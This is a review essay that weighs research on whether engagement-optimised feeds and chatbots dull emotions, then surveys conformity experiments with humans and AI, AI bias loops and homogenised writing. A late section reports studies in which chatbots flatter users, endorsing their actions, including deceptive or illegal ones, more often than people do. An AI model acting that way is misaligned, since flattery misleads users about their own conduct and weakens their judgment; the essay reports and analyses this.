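The evidence that engagement-optimised technology dulls people's emotions is mostly indirect. Researchers have surveyed heavy users, scanned a few dozen brains and run short experiments on boredom. They have not shown that a feed or chatbot tuned for engagement leaves people feeling less about the rest of their lives. Much of the research that critics cite is also about something other than emotional dulling. It covers four different things:

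| Subject | Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | A reduced capacity for pleasure | People rate how much they would enjoy their favourite food, hobbies and company |
| Alexithymia | Difficulty recognising and describing feelings | A 20-item questionnaire, the TAS-20, on matters such as how often people are confused about what they feel |
| Boredom | Wanting to do something satisfying but being unable to | People rate how bored they are now, or how easily they get bored |
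| Desensitisation | A weaker response to distressing material after repeated exposure | Heart rate, sweating or brain activity while people look at violence or pain |

Anhedonia comes closest to emotional dulling. Alexithymia is different because someone with it may feel a great deal but be unable to identify the emotion. A man whose heart pounds before a meeting, for example, may be unable to say whether he is afraid or angry. Boredom is usually temporary, and desensitisation can be narrow, as when a nurse gets used to blood but still grieves for a patient.

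### Distress more than numbness

The most direct survey, *Not Feeling It* (Thomas, Mittmann and colleagues, 2026), found no link between trouble controlling social media use and anhedonia, the loss of pleasure (β = −0.03, p = 0.56). The sample was 300 people aged 18 to 30, recruited through a polling company in Vienna. Each person named things they enjoyed in four areas, such as hobbies and food, and rated how much they would enjoy them now. People who had taken more kinds of drugs in the past month scored higher for anhedonia (β = 0.20), so the survey could detect a moderate link.

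Thomas and colleagues could still have missed an indirect effect because they adjusted for how often people met friends, went on trips and did other leisure activities. If social media dulls people by keeping them at home, this adjustment would hide some of the damage.

Larger analyses have linked problematic use to more negative emotion, but only weakly or not at all to less positive emotion. *Correlations between smartphone addiction and alexithymia, attachment style, and subjective well-being* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combined 110 studies with 96,680 participants. Smartphone addiction scores correlated with negative emotions at 0.31 and with positive emotions at −0.18. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found no significant link between watching short videos and positive feelings. Problematic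 use was linked to depression (r = 0.34), while ordinary use had only a weak link (r = 0.09) that disappeared when the researchers left out any one of several studies.

These results look more like ordinary distress than dulling, which should reduce sadness and worry as well as joy. One study in the review by Tang and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.66) between short-video addiction and a sense of emptiness, which is closer to dulling, but the finding needs to be replicated. Also, 55 of the review's 58 studies came from China.

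The best-known analysis of short videos, *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation, because the outcomes it combined did not include anhedonia, alexithymia or boredom. It covered 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that people who used short videos more had somewhat worse mental health (r = −0.21). Among the mental health measures, the links were strongest for stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33). The link with poor attention was stronger (−0.38).

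Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fast, stimulating videos might get people used to that level of stimulation, so that slower activities hold their attention less well. The analysis didn't test this hypothesis about why the correlations exist, though some news coverage, such as Tubefilter's *Brainrot is officially a scientific phenomenon* (2025), repeats it. Many of the studies questioned people only once, as esanum's *TikTok and Co* notes, so they can't show whether the video watching or the poor attention came first.

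### Trouble naming feelings

The link with alexithymia is stronger. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between alexithymia and smartphone addiction. If both scores followed bell curves, about 63% of the people in the top half for smartphone addiction would also be in the top half for alexithymia, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship Between Alexithymia and Mobile Phone Addiction Among Mainland Chinese Students*, found almost the same correlation, 0.41, among 23,387 students. But the two research teams shared several members and drew on the same body of Chinese research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tang and colleagues found only one study of alexithymia and short videos, with a correlation of 0.34.

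Most of these researchers don't think phones cause alexithymia. Ding and colleagues say it starts in childhood and grows stronger with age. They suggest that people who can't read their own feelings struggle with stress and relationships, and turn to their phones instead. Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction*, likewise treat alexithymia as one way insecurity leads people to overuse short videos. But they surveyed 342 students only once, so their results would fit equally well if the video use came first.

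### Whether dulled people seek stimulation

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether digital addiction or dulled emotion comes first, and few have done so. *Risk Factors of Smartphone Addiction*, a review of long-term studies, covers eight that looked at mental health more broadly. In five, problems such as depression and anxiety preceded smartphone addiction, and in the other three each predicted the other. A single study of people who are easily bored also found influence in both directions.

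One study, *The relationship between positive exercise experiences and mobile phone addiction tendencies*, comes close to testing whether phones weaken other pleasures. Researchers surveyed older adults three times about phone addiction and how positively they experienced exercise. People with higher addiction scores at the first survey had less positive experiences of exercise at the second (β = −0.23), but this effect vanished between the second and third surveys (β = −0.02). The reverse effect, in which people who enjoyed exercise became less addicted to their phones, was weaker at first but held in both periods.

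Even the first result can be explained without emotional dulling. People who spend more time sitting with a phone may get less fit, and exercise is less pleasant for unfit people.

Experiments in which people give up social media offer some indirect evidence about dulling. If feeds had blunted people's capacity for pleasure, quitting should gradually restore it, but people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram were only slightly happier after several weeks. That doesn't rule out dulling, because general mood is a crude measure of how much someone enjoys a meal or a friend's visit.

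### Switching videos to escape boredom

Experiments on boredom give better evidence about cause and effect, though only over a few minutes. Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, began by showing that bored people switch videos more often. They gave 140 adults ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. The typical participant skipped to the next video eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one.

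The researchers then tested whether switching reduces boredom. In most of the later experiments, each participant spent one period with a single video or article and another free to move on, in random order. Afterwards, they rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

| What people did | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Students predicted how they would feel | 4.59 | 3.56 |
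| Students watched one video or skipped between several | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Students watched a video straight through or skipped around in one | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Students watched videos they chose on YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| A broader group of adults read articles | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| A broader group of adults watched videos | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Students expected switching to make them less bored, and 81% said they would prefer to have the option. But other students were more bored when they could switch. In the two experiments that used videos chosen by the researchers, students who could switch also found the videos less satisfying and less meaningful. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that people who keep switching never get absorbed in anything, and that knowing about the alternatives makes the current video seem worse.

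The effects were small, from 0.16 to 0.25 SD, and the smallest came from the experiment most like normal viewing, in which students used YouTube. Switching there could lead to a much better video, whereas researchers had chosen the videos in the other student experiments to be equally interesting. A personalised feed may therefore reward switching more than most of these experiments did, although students were still slightly more bored when they used YouTube normally than when they stuck to one video.

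In the older and more varied groups, switching made no overall difference to boredom, but the results depended on the order of the two periods. People who were free to switch in the first period found the single video or article more boring afterwards, and Tam and Inzlicht suggest that the earlier variety may have raised their expectations. That would be a brief form of the dulling that critics describe. But boredom rose by about 0.4 or 0.5 points in the second period whichever order people followed, so they may just have been tiring of the experiment.

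Fifteen minutes of boredom is also very different from a lasting loss of feeling. If people swipe because they are bored, and swiping leaves them bored, the more obvious risk is that they will spend longer on the feed than they meant to.

### The claim that apps deplete dopamine

According to a popular explanation, apps "deplete dopamine", with each swipe using up some of the brain's supply until ordinary pleasures feel flat. To support this claim, a study would have to show that dopamine falls after heavy app use and recovers when people stop.

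The closest study is *Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity* (Westbrook, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which used PET to scan the brains of 22 healthy adults. Participants received a small dose of a radioactive tracer, a form of the substance from which the brain makes dopamine, so the scan showed how readily each person's brain could produce dopamine. Software also recorded every touch on their phones for about a month.

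People who devoted a larger share of their phone use to social apps had a lower capacity to make dopamine in the putamen, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. Total phone use had no significant link with this capacity, which is some evidence against the idea that screen use in general reduces it.

The result also doesn't show that social apps drain dopamine. Westbrook and colleagues scanned each person only once, so people with a lower capacity to make dopamine may simply have been more drawn to social apps. The scans measured that capacity, not how much dopamine the brain releases or has left. Parkinson's disease, which does destroy dopamine-producing cells, causes severe problems with movement, and these healthy volunteers had no such problems. The category of social apps also included chat and messaging services, so someone who texted her sister all day would have counted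 as a heavy social user without ever opening a ranked feed.

There are reasons to doubt that the correlation will hold up. Westbrook and colleagues hadn't predicted a correlation in the putamen, and they call for larger studies to replicate it. They also point out that one study found a higher capacity to make dopamine in people with a gambling addiction, the opposite of their own result. Earlier research had suggested similar correlations between this capacity and working memory, impulsivity and how often people blink, but a PET study of 94 people, *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, found that none of the three was a useful guide to it.

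Another small study looked at how the brain responds to rewards outside an app. *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response* describes 29 teenagers aged 13 to 15 who played a gambling game in a brain scanner. The researchers measured activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, whenever a gamble turned out better or worse than the player expected. This activity was weaker in teenagers who used their phones and social media more, and TikTok use accounted for most of this association.

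This result is consistent with feeds dulling people's response to other rewards. But the scanner tracked blood flow, not dopamine, and the study compared different teenagers at one point in time. Those who used their phones more were also more anxious and depressed, and anxious and depressed teenagers had weaker responses too. The heavy social media users also gambled more, so they evidently hadn't lost interest in rewards.

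Phones themselves can have the opposite effect on the brain. PsyPost's *Reduced gray matter and altered brain connectivity* covers a review in which people with problematic phone use had stronger activity in reward circuits when they saw notifications or pictures of a phone. Strong responses to phones and weak responses to other things would fit the theory that people can come to want something more without liking it more. Nobody has yet shown both changes developing in the same people as their use increased.

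### Getting used to violence

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether violent entertainment makes people care less about real suffering. Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman (2007) had students play a violent or a non-violent video game for 20 minutes and then watch footage of real violence. Those who had played the violent game had lower heart rates and sweated less during the footage, which the researchers took as a sign of desensitisation.

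This shows that a violent game can immediately weaken a bodily response, but not that the students cared less about the victims or that the effect lasted until the next morning. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes shooting at people on a screen may be briefly used to the sight of blood, just as a viewer tires of puppy clips.

A longer experiment by Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues (2023) found no such numbing. They recruited 89 men who hadn't played violent games before and assigned them to play either a very violent game or a version with the violence removed over two weeks. Before and after, the researchers scanned the men's brains while they saw other people in pain and looked at images of real violence. The violent game made no detectable difference to their empathy or to their response to the images. The researchers caution that years of play, or play by more vulnerable people, could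 have a different effect.

The longer experiment is better evidence against lasting dulling, at least from short exposure. We can't infer much about feeds from either experiment, because players choose violent games and know they are fiction, while a feed may show people footage of a real killing that they didn't choose to see. If violent clips hold people's attention, a ranking tuned for watch time will show more of them, so engagement optimisation could plausibly dull people by desensitising them. An experimenter could test this by reducing violent clips in some people's feeds for several months, then comparing their responses to news of a disaster with those of people whose feeds were unchanged.

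### When Facebook changed the mood of the feed

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on the emotional content of 689,003 users' feeds. One randomly selected group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Facebook hid a similar share of posts from control groups, regardless of content. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014).

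People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The differences were too small for anyone reading a friend's posts to notice. The largest was a drop of about one positive word in every 1,000 words written, or 0.02 SD.

A less famous result is that people who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind wrote slightly fewer words in total over the following days. This suggests that emotional posts keep people writing, which gives a company that optimises for engagement a reason to show more of them. It doesn't show dulling, because people can write less without feeling less or writing in a flatter tone.

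The researchers used software that counted emotional words, which is a poor guide to feelings. It can't tell when "great" is sarcastic, and people may write cheerfully because their friends are doing so. Even so, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) also found that emotional expression spreads between friends. Rain in one city affected the mood of Facebook users' posts there and of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry.

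The experiment caused a public outcry, mainly because Facebook had tried to alter people's emotions without asking them. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that nobody outside the project had properly reviewed its ethics. The researchers had argued in the paper that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent.

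PNAS, which published the paper, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. According to Live Science's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study*, the journal's editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but he was concerned that people had had no chance to opt out. Companies still run A/B tests that may affect users' moods. This case differed because Facebook measured the effect on emotion and published it.

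### Feeds that reward outrage

People who worry about dulling have to explain why social media seems so angry. William Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again later. The researchers confirmed the effect in experiments on a simulated Twitter, where they controlled the feedback. People also matched the amount of outrage normal in their network.

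The likes in this process come from other users, but the platform chooses to display them and rank posts by them. X's algorithm tends to amplify posts that clash with a user's values, and the political tweets that Twitter selected left readers angrier. Together, these studies give much stronger evidence that engagement optimisation inflames what people express than that it dulls what they feel.

Both could still be true, because people can express more than they feel. In a later study, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users, soon after they had posted, how outraged they had been. Readers of the posts generally thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they were. If people learn from likes to write furiously about things that hardly bother them, posts could become angrier while users felt no more than before, or even less. Anger could also rise while pleasure fell, since a person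 can lose interest in music and still be furious about politics.

A good test would randomly assign people to use, for about six months, either a feed ranked by engagement or one ranked by what they say they want to see. Researchers would count the outrage in their posts and ask them how they felt at random moments when they weren't using the app. They would also show everyone a few funny, moving and distressing films unrelated to the feed, and record how people rated the films and how much they sweated.

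If people with the engagement-ranked feed wrote angrier posts but responded less to the films, that would show that inflamed expression and dulled feeling can occur together. The researchers could then switch everyone to the same feed for a month and show the films again. A response that quickly returned to normal would suggest habituation, while one that stayed weak would be the first good evidence of lasting dulling.

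### Chatbots and emotional range

There is even less evidence about chatbots. The longer trials mostly measured loneliness, mood and attachment, not whether people became less responsive to other people's joys and troubles. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost some of their appeal over a month and improved people's mood less, but this could mean only that people got used to the chatbots.

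AI editing can also strip emotion from what people write, though someone who sends a flat, machine-polished letter of condolence may be heartbroken.

A companion chatbot might weaken empathy, because a user can receive sympathy from it for months without having to give any. A friend who is tired, or who wants to talk about her own divorce, might then seem like hard work. On the other hand, a shy person who practises putting feelings into words with a chatbot might get better at doing so with people, which could particularly help someone with alexithymia. Researchers could test both possibilities by recording pairs of friends talking about something upsetting, before and after one of them used a chatbot for several months, and measuring how accurately each could tell what the other had felt.

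## Experiments on yielding to other users and to AI

Psychologists have much better experiments on conformity than on emotional dulling, because they can see within seconds whether someone has changed an answer. In the best-known experiments, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch seated a volunteer among six to eight actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on some trials all the actors gave the same wrong one. The 123 volunteers went along with them on 36.8% of those trials (Franzen and Mader, 2023, *The power of social influence*).

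Three actors were enough to produce the full effect in Asch's conformity experiments, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Whether the actors were unanimous mattered more than the number of actors. When Asch added one ally who gave the correct answer, yielding fell to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Volunteers gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when the researchers paid them for correct answers. They also went along with the group on 38% of political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power.

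People yield for two main reasons. They may want the group to accept them (normative influence), or they may think the others know better (informational influence). Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues that helps to separate the two. When the researchers offered money for accuracy, people yielded less on an easy task but more on a hard one. This is consistent with people following others on easy questions to fit in and on hard questions to get the answer right.

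### Showing people what is popular

Many platforms show how many people have liked, shared or downloaded something. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect of such counts on a music site with 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned 14,341 visitors either to a group that saw only the names of bands and songs or to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

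Downloads were more unequal in every world than in the group without counts, and different worlds favoured different songs. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do either. The counts made people in the same world choose more similarly, but also made it harder to predict which songs they would choose.

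In the first version of the experiment, songs appeared in a grid in random order, so only the counts could have influenced people. In the second, the site listed songs by popularity, and success became even more unequal and less predictable. Conformity may not explain all of that increase, since people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list. Approval probably mattered little in either version, because visitors chose alone and had nobody to impress.

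False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, although the ranking as a whole did not stay reversed.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe a similar test on a live news site. The test covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 of these received an automatic upvote as soon as they appeared and 1,942 received a downvote, regardless of content. The false upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Users tended to correct the false downvotes.

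Experiments on other sites have had different results. In a later experiment on Reddit, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a false upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but did not produce the same herding on comments. A false downvote cut comments' scores by 37%, whereas users in the earlier experiment had corrected false downvotes. In *Culling the Herd* (2016), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues manipulated the likes on well-known films, and viewers corrected both inflated and deflated counts. The viewers may have relied less on the crowd because they already knew enough about the films.

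These experiments link conformity to a design choice more directly than most research on feeds, because the researchers changed only the popularity information and sometimes the order. Platforms can hide like counts, a measure that also features in a legal settlement by Meta. But counts also help people find good comments, and a company could display them without optimising for engagement. None of the experiments measured whether counts kept people on the site longer.

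### Whether a machine can exert social pressure

A machine can clearly give more accurate answers than its user, so informational influence should apply to it. It is less obvious that normative influence does, because a chatbot can't invite people to social events or gossip about them. Even among people, conformity depends on who applies the pressure. In a version of Asch's experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 58% when the others belonged to the volunteer's own group and 8% when they were outsiders.

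Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two influences separately in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. Sixty Americans played a doctor choosing between two diseases, A and B. Each received a symptom that pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time, plus diagnoses from one to three human or AI clinicians, who were also right two-thirds of the time. Every clue therefore doubles the odds of the disease it points to, and

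$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2^{\,w_1 s + w_2 h + w_3 m}$$

where $s$, $h$ and $m$ are the numbers of clues for A minus clues for B from the symptom, the humans and the machines. A perfect reasoner would give all three weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, a value of 1. Zhong and colleagues estimated the weights people actually used from how confident they were. The symptom got 1.41, the humans 1.00 and the machines 0.87.

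When the symptom points to B but two AI clinicians say A, the correct probability of A is 67%. The estimated weights imply that people would put it at about 56%, or 60% if the clinicians were human, ignoring a slight general preference for one disease. They would therefore do better to defer more. Following others is a mistake only when it gives their opinion more weight than it deserves. Asch's experiments can't show people giving others' opinions too little weight, because the actors were always wrong on the trials that counted.

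Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight participants gave to human advice to normative influence. But the human advisers were imaginary colleagues, so participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed. In a second study, where the advisers varied in accuracy, the preference for humans disappeared.

Comparing people's public and private answers can better distinguish the two reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some heard six actors on a video call give answers that most people would reject. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a short justification. Everyone then answered aloud and on a private form.

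Among people who had faced the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People were evidently going along with the humans to avoid disapproval. One participant explained the difference by asking, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, while the AI that gave none influenced them much less. This looks more like persuasion than conformity. The experiment compared one AI with six people, so it can't show whether one AI has more or less influence than one person.

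People seem to yield about as much to AI as to other people when the number and content of the opinions are the same. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed 354 South Korean adults four opinions under either ordinary Korean names or the names of well-known AI services. Participants moved slightly further towards the AI opinions, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the opinion completely. Those who felt lonely or excluded yielded less to AI than other participants did, but no less to humans. This counts against the idea that lonely people will defer to any machine, although none of the participants had spent months confiding in the AI.

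Experiments with robots have had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people did not conform significantly when Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with a group of robots, but they did in a different version by Salomons and colleagues. Vollmer and colleagues found that children yielded to robots while adults tended to resist. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes the same pattern across several studies, with children under ten the most likely to conform. The adults' resistance fits the other evidence, since they did not need a robot's help to judge the length of a line.

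### When several AIs agree

One AI model can speak through any number of characters, which lets a company create a majority at almost no cost. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed the results for 93 participants. The arguments were the same in every condition, with multiple agents taking turns to present them, so any extra effect came from the number of agents.

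Three agents that disagreed with a participant moved them 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people resisted the five. Participants reported more pressure to agree when they faced a group, and some wanted to belong to it. So machines can probably exert some normative influence, at least when they have names, cartoon faces and a chatty manner. But each experimental group had only about 30 people, and three agents had more effect than one on only one of the two topics.

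In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 participants in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did, and in a third, the agents changed sides one by one. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them. They ended up more confident when the agents changed sides one by one than when only one agent opposed them. The differences between conditions were smaller on questions of value.

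That experiment is weaker evidence of conformity because participants facing three opponents also heard more opposing arguments than those facing one. In addition, its main measure of opinion change counted movement in either direction, and some participants became more committed to their original view when the agents sounded scripted.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether 348 people in Japan were right to change their minds, which neither earlier experiment shows. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, or from the majority when the AIs disagreed.

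| Task and advice | Switched when the AI advice was right | Gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one AI | 59% | 51% |
| Income, three AIs split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Income, three AIs unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Reoffending, one AI | 36% | 27% |
| Reoffending, three AIs split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Reoffending, three AIs unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Dating, one AI | 42% | 44% |
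| Dating, three AIs split two to one | 37% | 35% |
| Dating, three AIs unanimous | 59% | 68% |

Unanimous AIs persuaded people far more often than a single AI or a split panel did, but people followed them about as readily when the AIs were wrong as when they were right. The rates at which people yielded can't be compared directly with Asch's, because his volunteers could see the answer, while these participants were right only about 64% of the time on their own. Participants also reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so most seem to have treated the AIs' agreement as evidence.

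On balance, following the advice helped. People advised by three AIs were more accurate than people advised by one on the income and dating tasks, while having five AIs did not improve accuracy further. A dissenting AI made people more willing to keep a correct answer, much as an ally did in Asch's experiments. But when a panel of five split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy.

How much weight a majority deserves depends on whether its members are independent. If both answers are equally likely at first and three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, agree, the chance that they are right is

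$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

If the three are copies of one model, they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is no more reliable than a single opinion, at 70%. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs fall somewhere in between, since they differed but had learned from the same data. An app that shows five characters from one model agreeing therefore encourages overconfidence. Lee and Lee warn that companies or political campaigns could stage such agreement, which they call "consensus theater".

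AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate.

### Learning an AI's bias

People can pick up a machine's errors and keep them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems exaggerated biases in human judgement, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people, partly because AI amplifies bias and partly because of how people perceive AI. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

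A simple model shows how such a loop could grow. Let $b$ be people's bias, $a$ the factor by which the AI exaggerates it, and $w$ how far people move towards the AI's judgement. After one round,

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + w\,(ab - b)$$

In an invented example, people lean 4 points towards judging ambiguous faces as sad, and an AI trained on their answers leans 6 points. If people move a fifth of the way towards the AI, they will lean 4.4 points. If the company then retrains the AI on their new answers, it will lean 6.6 points and people will drift to 4.84, though real people might notice the error or hear from someone who disagrees. If the AI copied people without exaggerating their bias ($a = 1$), the bias wouldn't grow.

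This loop can occur without engagement optimisation, as can the narrowing of choice that Chaney and colleagues simulated. But a company that trains its AI on users' reactions may strengthen the loop if users reward answers that match their existing bias.

### When the chatbot does the conforming

Sycophancy seems to be the reverse of yielding to AI, because the machine adopts the person's view. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also reported giving the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told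 them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this affects users. In the preprint's most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't. In another experiment, 804 people read a single reply after imagining themselves as someone in a quarrel whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong.

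| Difference with the flattering reply, on a seven-point scale | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to The Decoder, the effect remained when the replies had a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told that the replies came from an AI. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how they might see it, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

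The gap is between two chatbots, so some of it may come from the blunter one persuading people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions, and someone who feels vindicated may still apologise later. In the live experiment, some people may have been in the right. Even so, a shift of a full point on a seven-point scale after one conversation is large, and users' preference for flattery gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots flattering.

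With flattery, the chatbot yields to the user rather than the user to the chatbot, and the effect on variety of opinion is probably the opposite of conformity's. A writing assistant that favours one position could move all its users towards it, whereas a flatterer encourages two people on opposite sides of a quarrel to hold their positions more firmly. Both can still impair an individual's judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually wants an outside opinion, but they learn nothing from its agreement if it would have agreed whatever they had done.

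On the medical experiment's figures, someone who is 67% sure and hears an equally reliable, independent adviser agree should become 80% sure. If the adviser always agrees, they should stay at 67%. A user who mistakes an adviser that always agrees for an independent one will become too confident, much like one who counts five copies of a model as five opinions. Song and colleagues found a hint of both effects together. When the agents shared a participant's view, the participant ended up with a more extreme opinion with five agents than with three, although not significantly more extreme than with one.

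### Minutes of advice from untuned systems

Most of the experiments with AI lasted less than an hour, so they can't show how deference changes with longer use. People might stop checking a chatbot's answers after a year of good advice, or they might learn which questions it gets wrong and defer to it less. The popularity experiment on comments ran for five months, but it tracked the comments' scores, not whether individuals became more inclined to follow the crowd.

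Few researchers have tested a system that a company had tuned for engagement. Song and colleagues scripted most of what their agents said, Tsuchiya and Baba used simple statistical models, and Venerina and colleagues played recordings. Cheng and colleagues came closest, because training on users' approval can produce the kind of flattery they tested. But they modified a chatbot to flatter users and did not compare versions trained on different signals.

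A company could test whether training a chatbot on users' ratings makes users worse at telling its good advice from its bad. It would randomly give users one of two versions of the chatbot for six months, only one of them trained on ratings. Every few weeks, both groups would answer questions with known answers, first alone and then after seeing advice that was sometimes wrong. The researchers would need to compare how often users followed correct and incorrect advice, not just count how often they changed their minds, since a user who has learned that a chatbot is reliable ought to follow it more.

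## Evidence that people's writing and choices are becoming alike

People's writing and choices can become alike without the social influence studied in conformity experiments. Researchers have to compare whole groups to detect this, and their results depend heavily on how they measure variety.

### Measuring variety

One method measures the distance between texts. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat two lists, $x$ and $y$, as arrows and compare their directions:

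$$\text{similarity} = \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over all pairs of texts measures how alike a group's writing is.

The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an analysis of ideas for new toys in which only 6% of those produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those people came up with alone. This was the most extreme result among the tasks analysed.

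For films, songs or products, researchers usually measure how evenly people's choices are spread. They can do this for one person or for a whole population, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each read two books that none of the others has read. A recommender then persuades each of them to keep one of those books and add the same three bestsellers:

| | Before | After |
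|---|---|---|
| Books each person reads | 2 | 4 |
| Different books read by the group | 8 | 7 |
| Books that any two people share | 0 | 3 |

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that, with all but one of the recommenders it tested, simulated readers each read more widely, but any two of them came to have three-quarters of their books in common. Variety across the population fell by up to 28%.

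### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short plot idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure of how suitable and publishable they were. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

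The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group. That shift is 10.7% of the 8.1-point range of scores for unaided stories. With access to up to five ideas, it was 8.9%. Taking an idea benefits the individual writer but leaves readers with a narrower choice of stories.

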